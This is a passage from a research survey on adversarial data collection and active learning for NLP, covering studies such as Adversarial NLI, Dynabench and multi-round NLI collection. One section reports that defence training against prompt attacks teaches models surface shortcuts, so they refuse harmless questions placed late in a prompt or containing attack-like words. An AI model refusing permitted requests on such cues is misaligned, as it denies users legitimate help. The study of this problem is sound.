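Adding 40 positive reviews that contain "horror" removes the correlation, as editing every original review would. But adding 200 reverses it, and a model trained only on the new reviews would learn that "horror" always indicates praise. Nothing in a single adversarial round makes the writers stop at 40. Retraining the model might stop them, because these reviews would no longer fool it.

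An error also doesn't have to involve a shortcut. The linear model from the first section, which gives one robust and one spurious feature equal weight, mislabels 7.9% of ordinary examples. Over all examples, each feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the correct label. Among the errors, both have a mean of −0.32, so the robust feature is on average just as misleading as the spurious one. In real data, these errors could be on reviews whose opinion is hard to make out. Having other people check the examples should remove many such cases and leave a larger share in which only the spurious feature is misleading.

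The bonus can also distort the range of topics. A writer who finds that the model is good at dates will stop asking about them, even though real users will keep doing so. In an abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Samuel Bowman called the method useful for collecting training data but warned that it can make the mix of phenomena unrepresentative of the task.

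### Gains and leftover artifacts in Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples from three rounds, the last two of which used RoBERTa models as the adversary. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got 31.1% of the test examples right, slightly less than guessing would. Adding the new training data and the fact-checking dataset FEVER raised this to 53.7% and changed accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI by at most 0.2 points.

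They also compared training sets of equal size by replacing some of the ordinary examples with adversarial ones.

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% / 89.7% |
| Ordinary and adversarial examples | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% / 89.6% |

The paper concludes that models learn more per example from adversarial examples. This is clearly true on the adversarial tests, but on the ordinary tests the differences are half a point or less, with some favoring adversarial examples and some not.

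The stress tests give a better idea of what the model learned. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. It made almost no difference on three tests that target the best-known NLI shortcuts: negation (61.9% before, 62.2% after), word overlap (67.9% and 67.4%), and the SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong (84.5% and 84.7%). The writers had often fooled the model with numbers, which played a part in 38% of the first-round examples that the researchers analysed. The new data thus seem to have taught the model a skill it lacked without making it rely less on its old shortcuts.

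Adversarial writing also introduced its own artifacts. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three adversarial test sets, no better than the 33% expected from guessing, so the cues it had learned did not help there. When trained on the adversarial hypotheses instead, the model scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%.

Learning individual writers' habits may also have helped the model. Part of the test set came only from workers who had written none of the training examples. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 20.9 points on the whole test set but by 16.0 points on these workers' examples. The paper calls such differences negligible, but that seems to understate them, since they suggest that a fair part of the gain depends on having seen the same people's writing.

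### Stronger adversaries and less ordinary questions

Bartolo and colleagues tested how the data changes with the model workers try to fool. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, an older network without BERT's pretraining; BERT-large; and RoBERTa-large. Workers received $2.00 for a set of up to five questions and fooled the models on 59%, 47% and 44% of their attempts, respectively. Including training and checking, the project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

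The questions were harder to answer by matching words, as intended. A sentence that nearly repeated the question contained the answer to 57% of the SQuAD questions sampled, but to only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The questions were also harder for people. Three validators tried to answer each validation and test question, and for 12% to 17% of the questions, depending on which model the writers were trying to fool, none of them gave the writer's answer. The researchers removed these questions from the test sets but didn't check the training questions this way.

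The following F1 scores are for RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions of each kind. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and other researchers had built DROP with BiDAF as the adversary.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Written to fool BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
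| Written to fool RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

Training on any of the adversarial sets helped a great deal on the two adversarial tests. But on SQuAD and Natural Questions, the stronger the adversary, the worse RoBERTa did. Bartolo and colleagues think that stronger models push writers further from ordinary questions. Data collected against the weakest adversary worked best overall, with a small loss on SQuAD and gains on every other test.

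Some of the errors writers find are accidents of a single training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random start, it gave exactly the right answer to about 19% of the questions that had fooled the first version. They suggest using several models as the adversary, as the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI* did.

Adding all of SQuAD's roughly 88,000 training questions removed the loss on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.5 on SQuAD when its training data included the questions written to fool RoBERTa and 86.3 when it did not, while its score on the hardest test rose from 26.7 to 45.9. This evidence for the method is weaker than it looks, because different people had written SQuAD's questions years earlier under different instructions, and only two of the tests contained no questions written to fool a model.

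### A randomized comparison

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a pretrained model of similar design), and the third wrote questions without a model. The 741 writers worked from 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

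All three groups worked on the same passages and wrote five questions for each. They earned $0.75 per passage, and the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work.

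For each passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, they counted the successful questions. If there were three, for example, they put

- those three into the "fooled" set
- three of the same writer's five questions, chosen at random, into the "random" set
- three questions by an ordinary writer about the same passage into the "ordinary" set.

The three training sets therefore had the same passages and the same size, about 11,300 questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 other data sets, which include news, trivia, textbooks and biomedical articles. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the human one. Scores for the 12 other data sets are averaged.

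| Trained model | Test questions | Fooled | Random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Written to fool RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| RoBERTa | Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| ELECTRA | Written to fool RoBERTa | 13.8 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 12 other data sets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | 12 other data sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | 12 other data sets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

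Training on adversarial questions helped on the hardest adversarial test, especially for RoBERTa, but ordinary questions were better on the other 12 data sets. BERT scored higher on all 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it, and the gap was more than ten points on seven of them. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, for example, it scored 35.1 with ordinary questions and 23.5 with those that had fooled it. The paper reports nine of the 12 differences as statistically significant.

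RoBERTa and ELECTRA also did better on 11 of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions. The exception for both was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on the questions that had fooled the model and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. DROP's writers had also worked against a model, so this exception fits the pattern. When the writers tried to fool ELECTRA, the differences were smaller, but RoBERTa still did better with ordinary questions on ten of the 12 datasets, by up to 6.1 points.

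Comparing sets of equal size favours the adversarial questions, because they cost more to collect. Writers earned 15 cents for an ordinary question and 30 cents for a successful adversarial one, not counting failed attempts, so the same budget would have bought at least twice as many ordinary questions.

One weakness of the experiment as a test of the method is that the ordinary questions were almost as hard for BERT as the adversarial ones. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 32.5% of the ordinary test questions and 29.6% of the random adversarial ones. One reason is that the researchers had selected passages on which BERT had failed at least once, but ordinary writers were also producing plenty of difficult questions without trying. Bartolo and colleagues had expected adversarial writing to be most useful on mature data sets, where models already do as well as people and learn little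 from ordinary questions, but the randomized study didn't test that case.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The random set separates the effect of trying to fool BERT from the effect of keeping only the examples that fooled it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. This fits the adversarial tests, where RoBERTa gained 8.5 points from the random set and only 0.6 more from the set of examples that fooled BERT.

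On the 12 other data sets, the pattern was reversed. For BERT, replacing ordinary questions with random adversarial ones lowered the average score by 3.0 points, and using only the adversarial questions that fooled the model lowered it by another 6.8. The drops were 1.3 and 4.6 points for RoBERTa, and 1.4 and 5.0 for ELECTRA. The random adversarial questions gave a better score than the ones that fooled the model in all 36 comparisons.

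Selection probably did more harm than these figures show. The fooled set had 11,330 training questions on 3,412 passages, an average of 3.3 of the five questions per passage. At least two thirds of the random set must therefore have fooled BERT too, and a set with fewer such questions might have done even better.

One likely reason is the type of question that fools the model. Kaushik and colleagues tallied the first words of the 1,130 validation questions of each kind and classified samples of 100.

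| Type of question | Fooled | Random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "what" | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Begins with "who" | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| Begins with "when" | 50 | 103 | 148 |
| Needs numerical reasoning (of 100) | 11 | 18 | 7 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so writers asked about them less often and fooled it less often when they did. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed about half of the remaining "when" questions. A model trained on the resulting data sees few examples of a kind of question that is common elsewhere. The samples for numerical reasoning are small, and there was no such difference when ELECTRA was the adversary.

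Faulty questions are another likely reason. A question with the wrong answer highlighted will nearly always "fool" a good model. Suppose 10% of the questions have a wrong answer, and the model fails on all of these and on 30% of the others. It then fails on 37% of the questions, and more than a quarter of those (10 out of 37) are faulty. One published example from the fooled set is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which has no single short answer. Other workers checked only a fifth of the questions, so many like it may have remained in the training data. The study didn't measure how much of the loss came from faulty questions and how much from the change in question types.

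### Mixing in the original data

A project that already has ordinary data would normally add adversarial examples to it. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions that they had used to train the adversaries. The scores are again exact match.

| Training questions | BERT, 12 data sets | RoBERTa, 12 data sets | RoBERTa, written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
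| Original questions | 20.2 | 46.6 | 15.7 |
| Original and fooled | 29.3 | 42.2 | 25.2 |
| Original and random | 33.6 | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Original and ordinary | 35.4 | 47.7 | 16.1 |

Training on the fooled set and the original questions together prevented any real loss on the original task. RoBERTa scored 41.4 on the original validation questions when trained on the fooled set alone, 72.6 when trained on both, and 73.5 when trained on the original questions alone.

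However, adding the questions that had fooled a model lowered RoBERTa's score on ten of the 12 other data sets, by 4.4 points on average over all 12, even though the training set had grown by half. Adding the random questions did not cause this drop and kept nearly all of the gain on the adversarial test. A project that collects adversarial examples should therefore keep the failed attempts, which it has already paid for, and mix all the examples with ordinary data. *Adversarial NLI* did both, which may be one reason why accuracy on ordinary data held up.

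Kaushik and colleagues also suggest giving writers existing questions to edit until the model fails. This should keep the range of topics closer to the original, though editors also favour certain changes, as the NLI edits showed.

### New shortcuts from adversarial examples

Developers now train large language models on examples of attacks to teach the models to refuse harmful requests or ignore hostile instructions hidden in a document. Researchers compile many of these examples from known attack patterns instead of having people write them against a live model, so the evidence is indirect. But the same problem can arise, because a model can learn to recognise the attacks by their appearance if they look alike.

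*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that had been trained to resist prompt attacks. In the training data, the hostile instruction often came late in the prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted refusals. Without defence training, Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions. After one kind of defence training, it refused 90% of them but only 6% of the first questions. The model had evidently learned to refuse questions because they came late in the prompt.

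The evidence on individual words is more mixed. Two separate filter programs rejected 9% and 14% of ordinary harmless prompts, but more than half of the harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. Removing those words lowered the rejections from 54% to 24% for one filter, but only from 59% to 48% for the other, so the words were only part of the cause. The effect was much weaker in the trained language models, one of which refused none of these prompts. The paper also reports lower accuracy on unfamiliar topics, but it doesn't compare this with accuracy on familiar topics, so the training may have made the models worse overall. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that several models with this kind of training often failed at ordinary multi-step tasks, and they also attribute the failures to shortcuts.

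Correct labels don't prevent spurious correlations. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a data set for training models that judge whether another model's response is harmful. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". Each label may be right, but a classifier trained on them learns to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained to refuse, which learn to treat harmless phrases from the harmful training examples as cues for refusing. Small, fixed sets of attacks are also a poor sample of language, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that models trained on them remain vulnerable to simple rewordings.

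Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, so that the same words and positions occur with both labels. Edited data relies on the same logic. They did not test the idea, and they consider it unclear how such examples would affect the balance between rejecting attacks and answering harmless requests. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes in this way and reports fewer wrongful refusals and better resistance to attacks.

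## Repeating adversarial collection over many rounds

If the model in an adversarial collection never changes, writers can repeat one trick until it distorts the data, as with the favourable reviews that contained "horror". Once the researchers retrain the model, the old trick should stop earning a bonus, and writers have to look for another weakness. Frequent updates should make the new examples cover more of the task, though they also make the model harder to fool. The randomized study of question answering, in which ordinary questions mostly beat adversarial ones, ran for only one round, so it couldn't test this.

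### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, did test it, using NLI. Many rounds on a data set of normal size would take years, so they shrank the task. The only premises were ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the family of the physicist Michael Faraday. There were two labels, entailed and not entailed. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses in one of three groups:

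- The no-model group wrote without feedback, as for an ordinary data set.
- The fixed-model group saw the predictions of a RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, and earned a bonus for each confirmed error. This model stayed the same throughout.
- The updated-model group started with the same model, but after each round the researchers trained it further on everything the group had written so far.

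Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds, at about one round a day. Workers wrote ten hypotheses in a row about one paragraph, so those with a model had time to learn its weaknesses. At least three other people then labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a hypothesis if the first three agreed or, when they didn't, if four out of five did. This left 7,684 hypotheses from the no-model group, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

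For the test set, three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, without a model. They dropped 21 that crowd workers too often labelled differently. People labelled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After that, RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off with the ordinary data but kept rising with the adversarial data. By round 20, it had reached 84.4% with the updated-model data. That is 26% fewer errors than with the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy with the ordinary data, even though the updated-model data had 10% fewer examples. Accuracy with the fixed-model data was in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The best model still scored almost nine points below people, despite having about 700 training examples for every paragraph.

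Part of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa, the model the writers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, another pretrained model, it scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The ranking was the same as for RoBERTa, but the updated-model data prevented only 16% of the errors ALBERT made with the ordinary data.

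An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider it better value, because adding more ordinary data had stopped helping. For a small project, ordinary data are better value. The money for four adversarial rounds pays for eight ordinary ones, and ordinary data gave better results even when both methods had run for four rounds.

### How the data changed

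Updating the model seems to have changed what writers looked for, judging by the hypotheses they wrote. Their success rate stayed roughly constant against the fixed model but fell against the updated one, and writers facing the updated model used increasingly complex sentences.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
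| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailed share where word overlap exceeds 90% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Entailed share of all hypotheses | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

Hypotheses written against the fixed model resembled each other the most, which is what one would expect if writers reused their tricks.

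Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 75.4% on the ordinary data to 69.7% on the updated-model data, but this drop overstates the improvement. Accuracy was just as low on data collected against a fixed model, so updating made no difference here. The labels were also more evenly balanced in the adversarial sets, and the hypothesis-only model's lead over always choosing the more common label shrank only from 16.9 points on the ordinary data to 15.1 on the updated-model data. Not all of this accuracy comes from artifacts, because with only ten paragraphs, a model that never sees them can still learn facts about them from the other hypotheses.

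The improvement in word overlap is clearer. In the ordinary data, the entailed share was 12.7 points higher among hypotheses with high overlap than among all hypotheses. In the updated-model data, the difference was 1.9 points.

### What the result leaves open

Cleaner data didn't make the models more robust on other datasets. On HANS and MultiNLI, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the starting model. MultiNLI wasn't a very demanding test, because the starting model had already trained on that corpus. The HANS result is more disappointing, since HANS tests for reliance on word overlap. A few thousand hypotheses about ten paragraphs were probably too few to undo what RoBERTa had learned from hundreds of thousands of earlier examples.

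In this experiment, as in the randomized study, ordinary examples were better than adversarial ones when there was little data. Adversarial data can lose this disadvantage as collection continues. Data collected against a fixed model also overtook the ordinary data, so some of the reversal must come from continued collection rather than from updating the model.

Using only ten paragraphs may explain much of this. After a few hundred hypotheses about the same paragraph, ordinary writers have presumably written most of the obvious ones, while writers who must fool a model have to look for less obvious ones. In the randomized study, each writer wrote only five questions about a passage. If a project can keep supplying new texts, ordinary data might keep helping for much longer. The randomized study's main finding, that models trained on adversarial questions did worse on data from other sources,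 also still stands. Wallace and colleagues found neither a loss nor a gain on such data.

### Why further rounds can stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed repeated rounds mathematically. In their model, training always finds a classifier whose error rate on its training data is at most $\varepsilon$, and writers can find all of its errors. The next classifier trains on an equal mix of the original data and the errors of each earlier classifier. A vote among the classifiers determines the final prediction.

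With three classifiers, the vote is wrong only where at least two of them are. The first is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of the original data. Half of the second one's training data consists of the first one's errors, so it can repeat at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of them. It is also wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the original data, which makes up the other half. The third can repeat at most $3\varepsilon$ of either one's errors. If the original data represent the task and have no wrong labels, the vote's error rate is therefore at most

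$$\varepsilon \cdot 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon \cdot 3\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon \cdot 3\varepsilon = 11\varepsilon^2$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds are not guaranteed to improve on this order of $\varepsilon^2$, because later classifiers can forget what earlier rounds taught. For example, the mix has 20 equal parts by the twentieth round, so a classifier with a 5% error rate could get one whole part wrong and still satisfy the assumption. This is a worst case, and Wallace and colleagues' models kept improving after the third round, but progress also stalled in simulations on two common data sets.

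Wrong labels also make up a larger share of the model's apparent errors as it improves over the rounds. Suppose that 2% of all attempts have a wrong label and that the model errs on 20% of the others. About one in eleven of its apparent errors then comes from a wrong label. If the model improves until it errs on only 2% of the others, about half of its apparent errors do. Checking therefore has to get stricter as the model improves. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the checks removed 37% of the hypotheses written against the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones.

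*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing each new model on the examples from every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, which would expose forgetting. It also suggests, as Bartolo and colleagues do, using several models as the adversary, preferably with different architectures.

### Telling writers what to avoid

Writers learn from an updated model only that an old way of fooling it no longer works. The people running the project can see the whole data set, so they can tell writers which habits are making the data worse.

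Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this while collecting 41,255 examples for hate speech detection over four rounds. In the second round, they noticed that some of their 20 trained annotators were reusing one sentence and changing only the name of the group, to cover more groups and raise their success rate. The researchers banned such templates, asked for more realistic entries, and in the next round had annotators draw on real hateful posts. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. There was no comparison group, and about half of the entries after the first round were edits that changed the label, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the updates, the instructions, the edits or simply more data.

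For a controlled comparison, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had three groups of 30 to 37 crowd workers write NLI hypotheses for five weeks, with about 3,500 examples per group each week. None of the groups tried to fool a model. One worked without guidance. For the other two, linguists looked for artifacts after each round and changed the task in two ways:

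- They banned the words most closely tied to each label. By the fifth week, workers could not use "no", "not" or "never" in a contradiction, or "there" and "some" in an entailed sentence.
- They paid 5 to 10 cents extra for optional challenges, such as writing an entailed sentence that shares no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise.

One of the guided groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom, which made no measurable difference to the data.

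The guidance reduced artifacts. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the data grew, but more slowly in the guided ones. Models trained on the guided data also did better on the HANS examples for two of its three faulty rules, although the difference was statistically clear only for models also trained on MultiNLI. Guidance did not improve results on MultiNLI's other genres or on *Adversarial NLI*. Workers attempted only 21% to 29% of the challenges, and Parrish and colleagues think that higher bonuses would have produced larger effects.

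Explicit guidance thus improved results on a known shortcut, which 20 rounds of model updates had not done, but neither approach improved models' performance on new sources. Without the chatroom, guidance raised the cost of an example by 31%, from about 38 to 50 cents. Most of the increase paid for the linguists' 10 to 12 hours of work a week. If rounds were ten times as large and the analysis took no longer, the increase would be only about 7%.

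*Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduces VAIDA, a system that warns people while they are still writing an example. It scores the example on seven properties, including its word overlap with the premise, its similarity to existing examples and how strongly its words are associated with one label. The writer sees a red, yellow or green light for each property and can ask for suggested replacement words.

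In a study with 23 writers, VAIDA reduced artifacts by 45.8% and made the work feel less demanding. But the 45.8% comes from the same scores the writers were trying to improve. BERT's accuracy fell by 31.3% on the hardest version of the examples, but a program had altered that version to fool a model, and such alterations can also make labels wrong. The main study produced 345 examples and used them only to test existing models, so it doesn't show whether training on such examples makes a model rely less on shortcuts.

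### Dynabench and human writers in 2026

Wallace and colleagues ran their experiment on Dynabench, an open-source platform that Facebook AI Research created for adversarial data collection. It runs in a web browser and can show writers which words most influenced the model's prediction. Its first tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) added a tool that lets anyone set up a new task with a short configuration file.

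In an early test on the platform, writers tried to fool a sentiment model, some by writing their own sentences and others by editing a sentence from a real review. Kiela and colleagues found that the edited sentences were more varied, which supports the earlier suggestion to give adversarial writers existing text.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, later took over Dynabench and reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, also used the platform to collect submissions and host its leaderboards, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The working group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, presents Dynabench as an active platform and describes plans for experiments with large language models, but lists a sustainable funding model as something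 the group still needs to find.

Some interest has shifted to automation. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes Dynabench as the clearest precedent for tests that renew themselves. It outlines a loop for testing robots and similar agents in which software looks for failures and proposes new cases for people to approve.

Human-written text has also become harder to obtain. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, including 100 who had paid crowd workers to write text. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often (60%), so others may have missed some cases. A bonus for fooling a model could make this worse, since a worker can ask one language model for examples that fool another, and checking the labels wouldn't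 reveal it.

A small, trained team like Vidgen and colleagues' is easier to supervise, but each member's habits shape more of the data. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a model on text by annotators whose writing it had not trained on, its performance dropped substantially. No one seems to have run a trial as long as Wallace and colleagues' with a current large language model, so the evidence for many rounds still comes mainly from experiments with RoBERTa.

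### When to start, update and stop

None of these studies compared rules for running the rounds, so any rule is partly a judgement. The evidence favours starting with ordinary examples and switching to adversarial ones once adding ordinary examples no longer raises accuracy on a non-adversarial test set. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, adversarial data began to outperform ordinary data after about 2,200 hypotheses, or 220 per paragraph. With a steady supply of new texts, the switch should come much later. A project with the budget for only two or three adversarial rounds should probably collect ordinary examples instead.

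Rounds should be small so that no single trick can dominate the data before the next model update. Wallace and colleagues updated their model after every 550 hypotheses. An earlier update makes sense if word counts show that the new examples have started to reverse an old correlation. Each new model should train on the ordinary data, the attempts that failed to fool the model, and the data from all earlier rounds. The break between rounds is also the time to revise the annotators' instructions.

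A project should stop collecting data when accuracy on the independent test set and on a challenge set hasn't risen for two or three rounds. A falling success rate isn't enough reason to stop, because it may just mean that the model is improving, but it does mean more work for each confirmed error. If confirmed errors fall from 20% of attempts to 5%, each one takes 20 attempts on average instead of five. A project should stop sooner if checkers reject a growing share of the apparent errors, or if accuracy on ordinary data or earlier rounds falls and retraining on a more even mix doesn't restore it.

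## Choosing which examples people should label

People need minutes to invent an example that fools a model. Many projects already have far more unlabelled text than they can pay people to label, and some of it will contain exceptions to the model's shortcuts, such as hostile reviews of Spielberg films. Active learning uses the model's predictions to search for these texts, so people only have to label them. The method has found exceptions efficiently in several image data sets. The evidence from text is much weaker, and one likely reason is that a model can be confident about the exceptions it gets wrong.

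### The loop and its query rules

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. People label a small random sample, called the seed set.
2. The researchers train a model on it, usually by fine-tuning a pretrained one.
3. The model assigns label probabilities to the unlabelled texts, which together form the pool. A query rule turns these probabilities into a ranking.
4. People label the texts at the top of the ranking.
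5. The researchers add this batch to the training data, train the model again and return to step 3, until the money runs out or accuracy on a separate test set stops rising.

Most query rules look for texts about which the model is uncertain, an approach known as uncertainty sampling. Let $p_1(x)$ be the highest probability that the model gives to any label for text $x$, and $p_2(x)$ the second highest. The three common rules select

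$$\text{least confidence: } \arg\min_x\, p_1(x), \qquad \text{margin: } \arg\min_x\, \big[p_1(x) - p_2(x)\big], \qquad \text{entropy: } \arg\max_x\, -\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$$

With two labels, all three produce the same ranking. With three or more they can differ, as these invented NLI predictions show:

| Probabilities of the three labels | Highest | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
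| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The margin rule selects the first pair of sentences, where the model gives two labels nearly equal probability. The other two rules select the second pair, where the probability is spread across all the labels.

Practitioners also use these simple rules. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 practitioners for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, and the respondents described 33 recent projects with human annotators. Uncertainty sampling was the most common choice, usually with small models such as BERT, and only two projects used a model with a billion parameters or more. Most studies instead simulate the annotators by hiding the labels in an existing data set and revealing each one when the rule selects that example.

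### Why uncertain examples can expose a shortcut

In the linear model from the first section, the robust and the spurious feature each have a weight of 1/3. A typical positive example has a value of 1 on both, so its score is 2/3. If the spurious feature is −1 instead, the score is 0, which is on the boundary between the labels. Uncertainty sampling would therefore pick this example early, even though nobody has marked which feature is spurious. Its label then provides evidence for one feature over the other, which a typical example can't do because its two features agree.

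In a hypothetical pool of reviews, a shortcut gives the right label 95% of the time. If people label 200 reviews at random, the shortcut will fail on about 10 of them. If a query rule picks these exceptions 30% of the time, 200 labels will include about 60. The shortcut is then right for only 70% of the labelled reviews, so the model gains much less from relying on it. Finding 60 exceptions at random would take about 1,200 labels.

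The rule deliberately skews the sample, so a project needs a random test set, separate from the queried reviews, to estimate how well a model will do in practice.

### Results on images and on reviews

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, compared least-confidence queries with random selection on three image data sets and one text data set. They used BiT, a pretrained image model, and RoBERTa-large for text. The last column shows how many randomly selected examples the model needed per queried example to reach the same accuracy.

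| Data set | Difference between training and test data | Accuracy gain | Random labels per queried label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (edited photos) | Background matches the bird in 95% of training and 50% of test images | 11 points | 5 |
| Treeperson (photos) | Buildings go with people, and trees with their absence, in 90% of training and 50% of test images | 2 points | 1.6 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 |
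| Amazon (review texts) | New reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 |

The Waterbirds task is to tell land birds from water birds. The model started with 40 labelled photos and received 320 more, five at a time. The queries picked birds on the wrong background far more often than chance would, and accuracy on such birds rose by 25 points. The advantage over random selection grew as the researchers strengthened the correlation between bird type and background in the training data, up to 95%.

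Only Waterbirds and Treeperson have a known spurious correlation, so all of the study's direct evidence about shortcuts comes from images. In the Amazon experiment, which predicted star ratings, the queries favoured low ratings and rare product categories, which is useful but different from finding exceptions to a shortcut. The saving was also small in absolute terms, at a little over 20 labels out of about 100.

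Active learning lost its advantage when Tamkin and colleagues repeated the image experiments with networks that had no pretraining. It did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. On Waterbirds, the network without pretraining picked too many photos with water in the background, whichever bird they showed. A network has to represent the bird and the background separately before a conflict between them can make it uncertain.

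To test this explanation, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the combination of bird and background from each network's internal representations. It was right 40% of the time with the pretrained network and 31% with the untrained one, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They call the combinations "far more" separable after pretraining, which overstates a nine-point difference. The pretraining also has to suit the task. The pretrained model gained nothing from active learning on tissue samples or satellite photos, which look very different from the images it was pretrained on. The study has no comparison of this kind for text.

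Later work shows that pretraining isn't enough for text. In *ALVIN*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024) tested BERT on six data sets for sentiment, NLI and paraphrase detection. With 10% of the pool labelled, selecting examples by entropy gave an average in-distribution accuracy of 78.2%, against 76.5% for random selection. Out of distribution, the scores were 64.9% and 64.7%.

They also tested how easily a small classifier could detect the negation cue in the NLI model's representations. The classifier was right 93.7% of the time after entropy queries and 87.2% after random selection, so the queries had made the cue more prominent. That doesn't prove that the model relied on the cue more, and the model trained on queried data did slightly better on the negation stress test (39.6% against 37.5%).

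### Learning from the order of the queries

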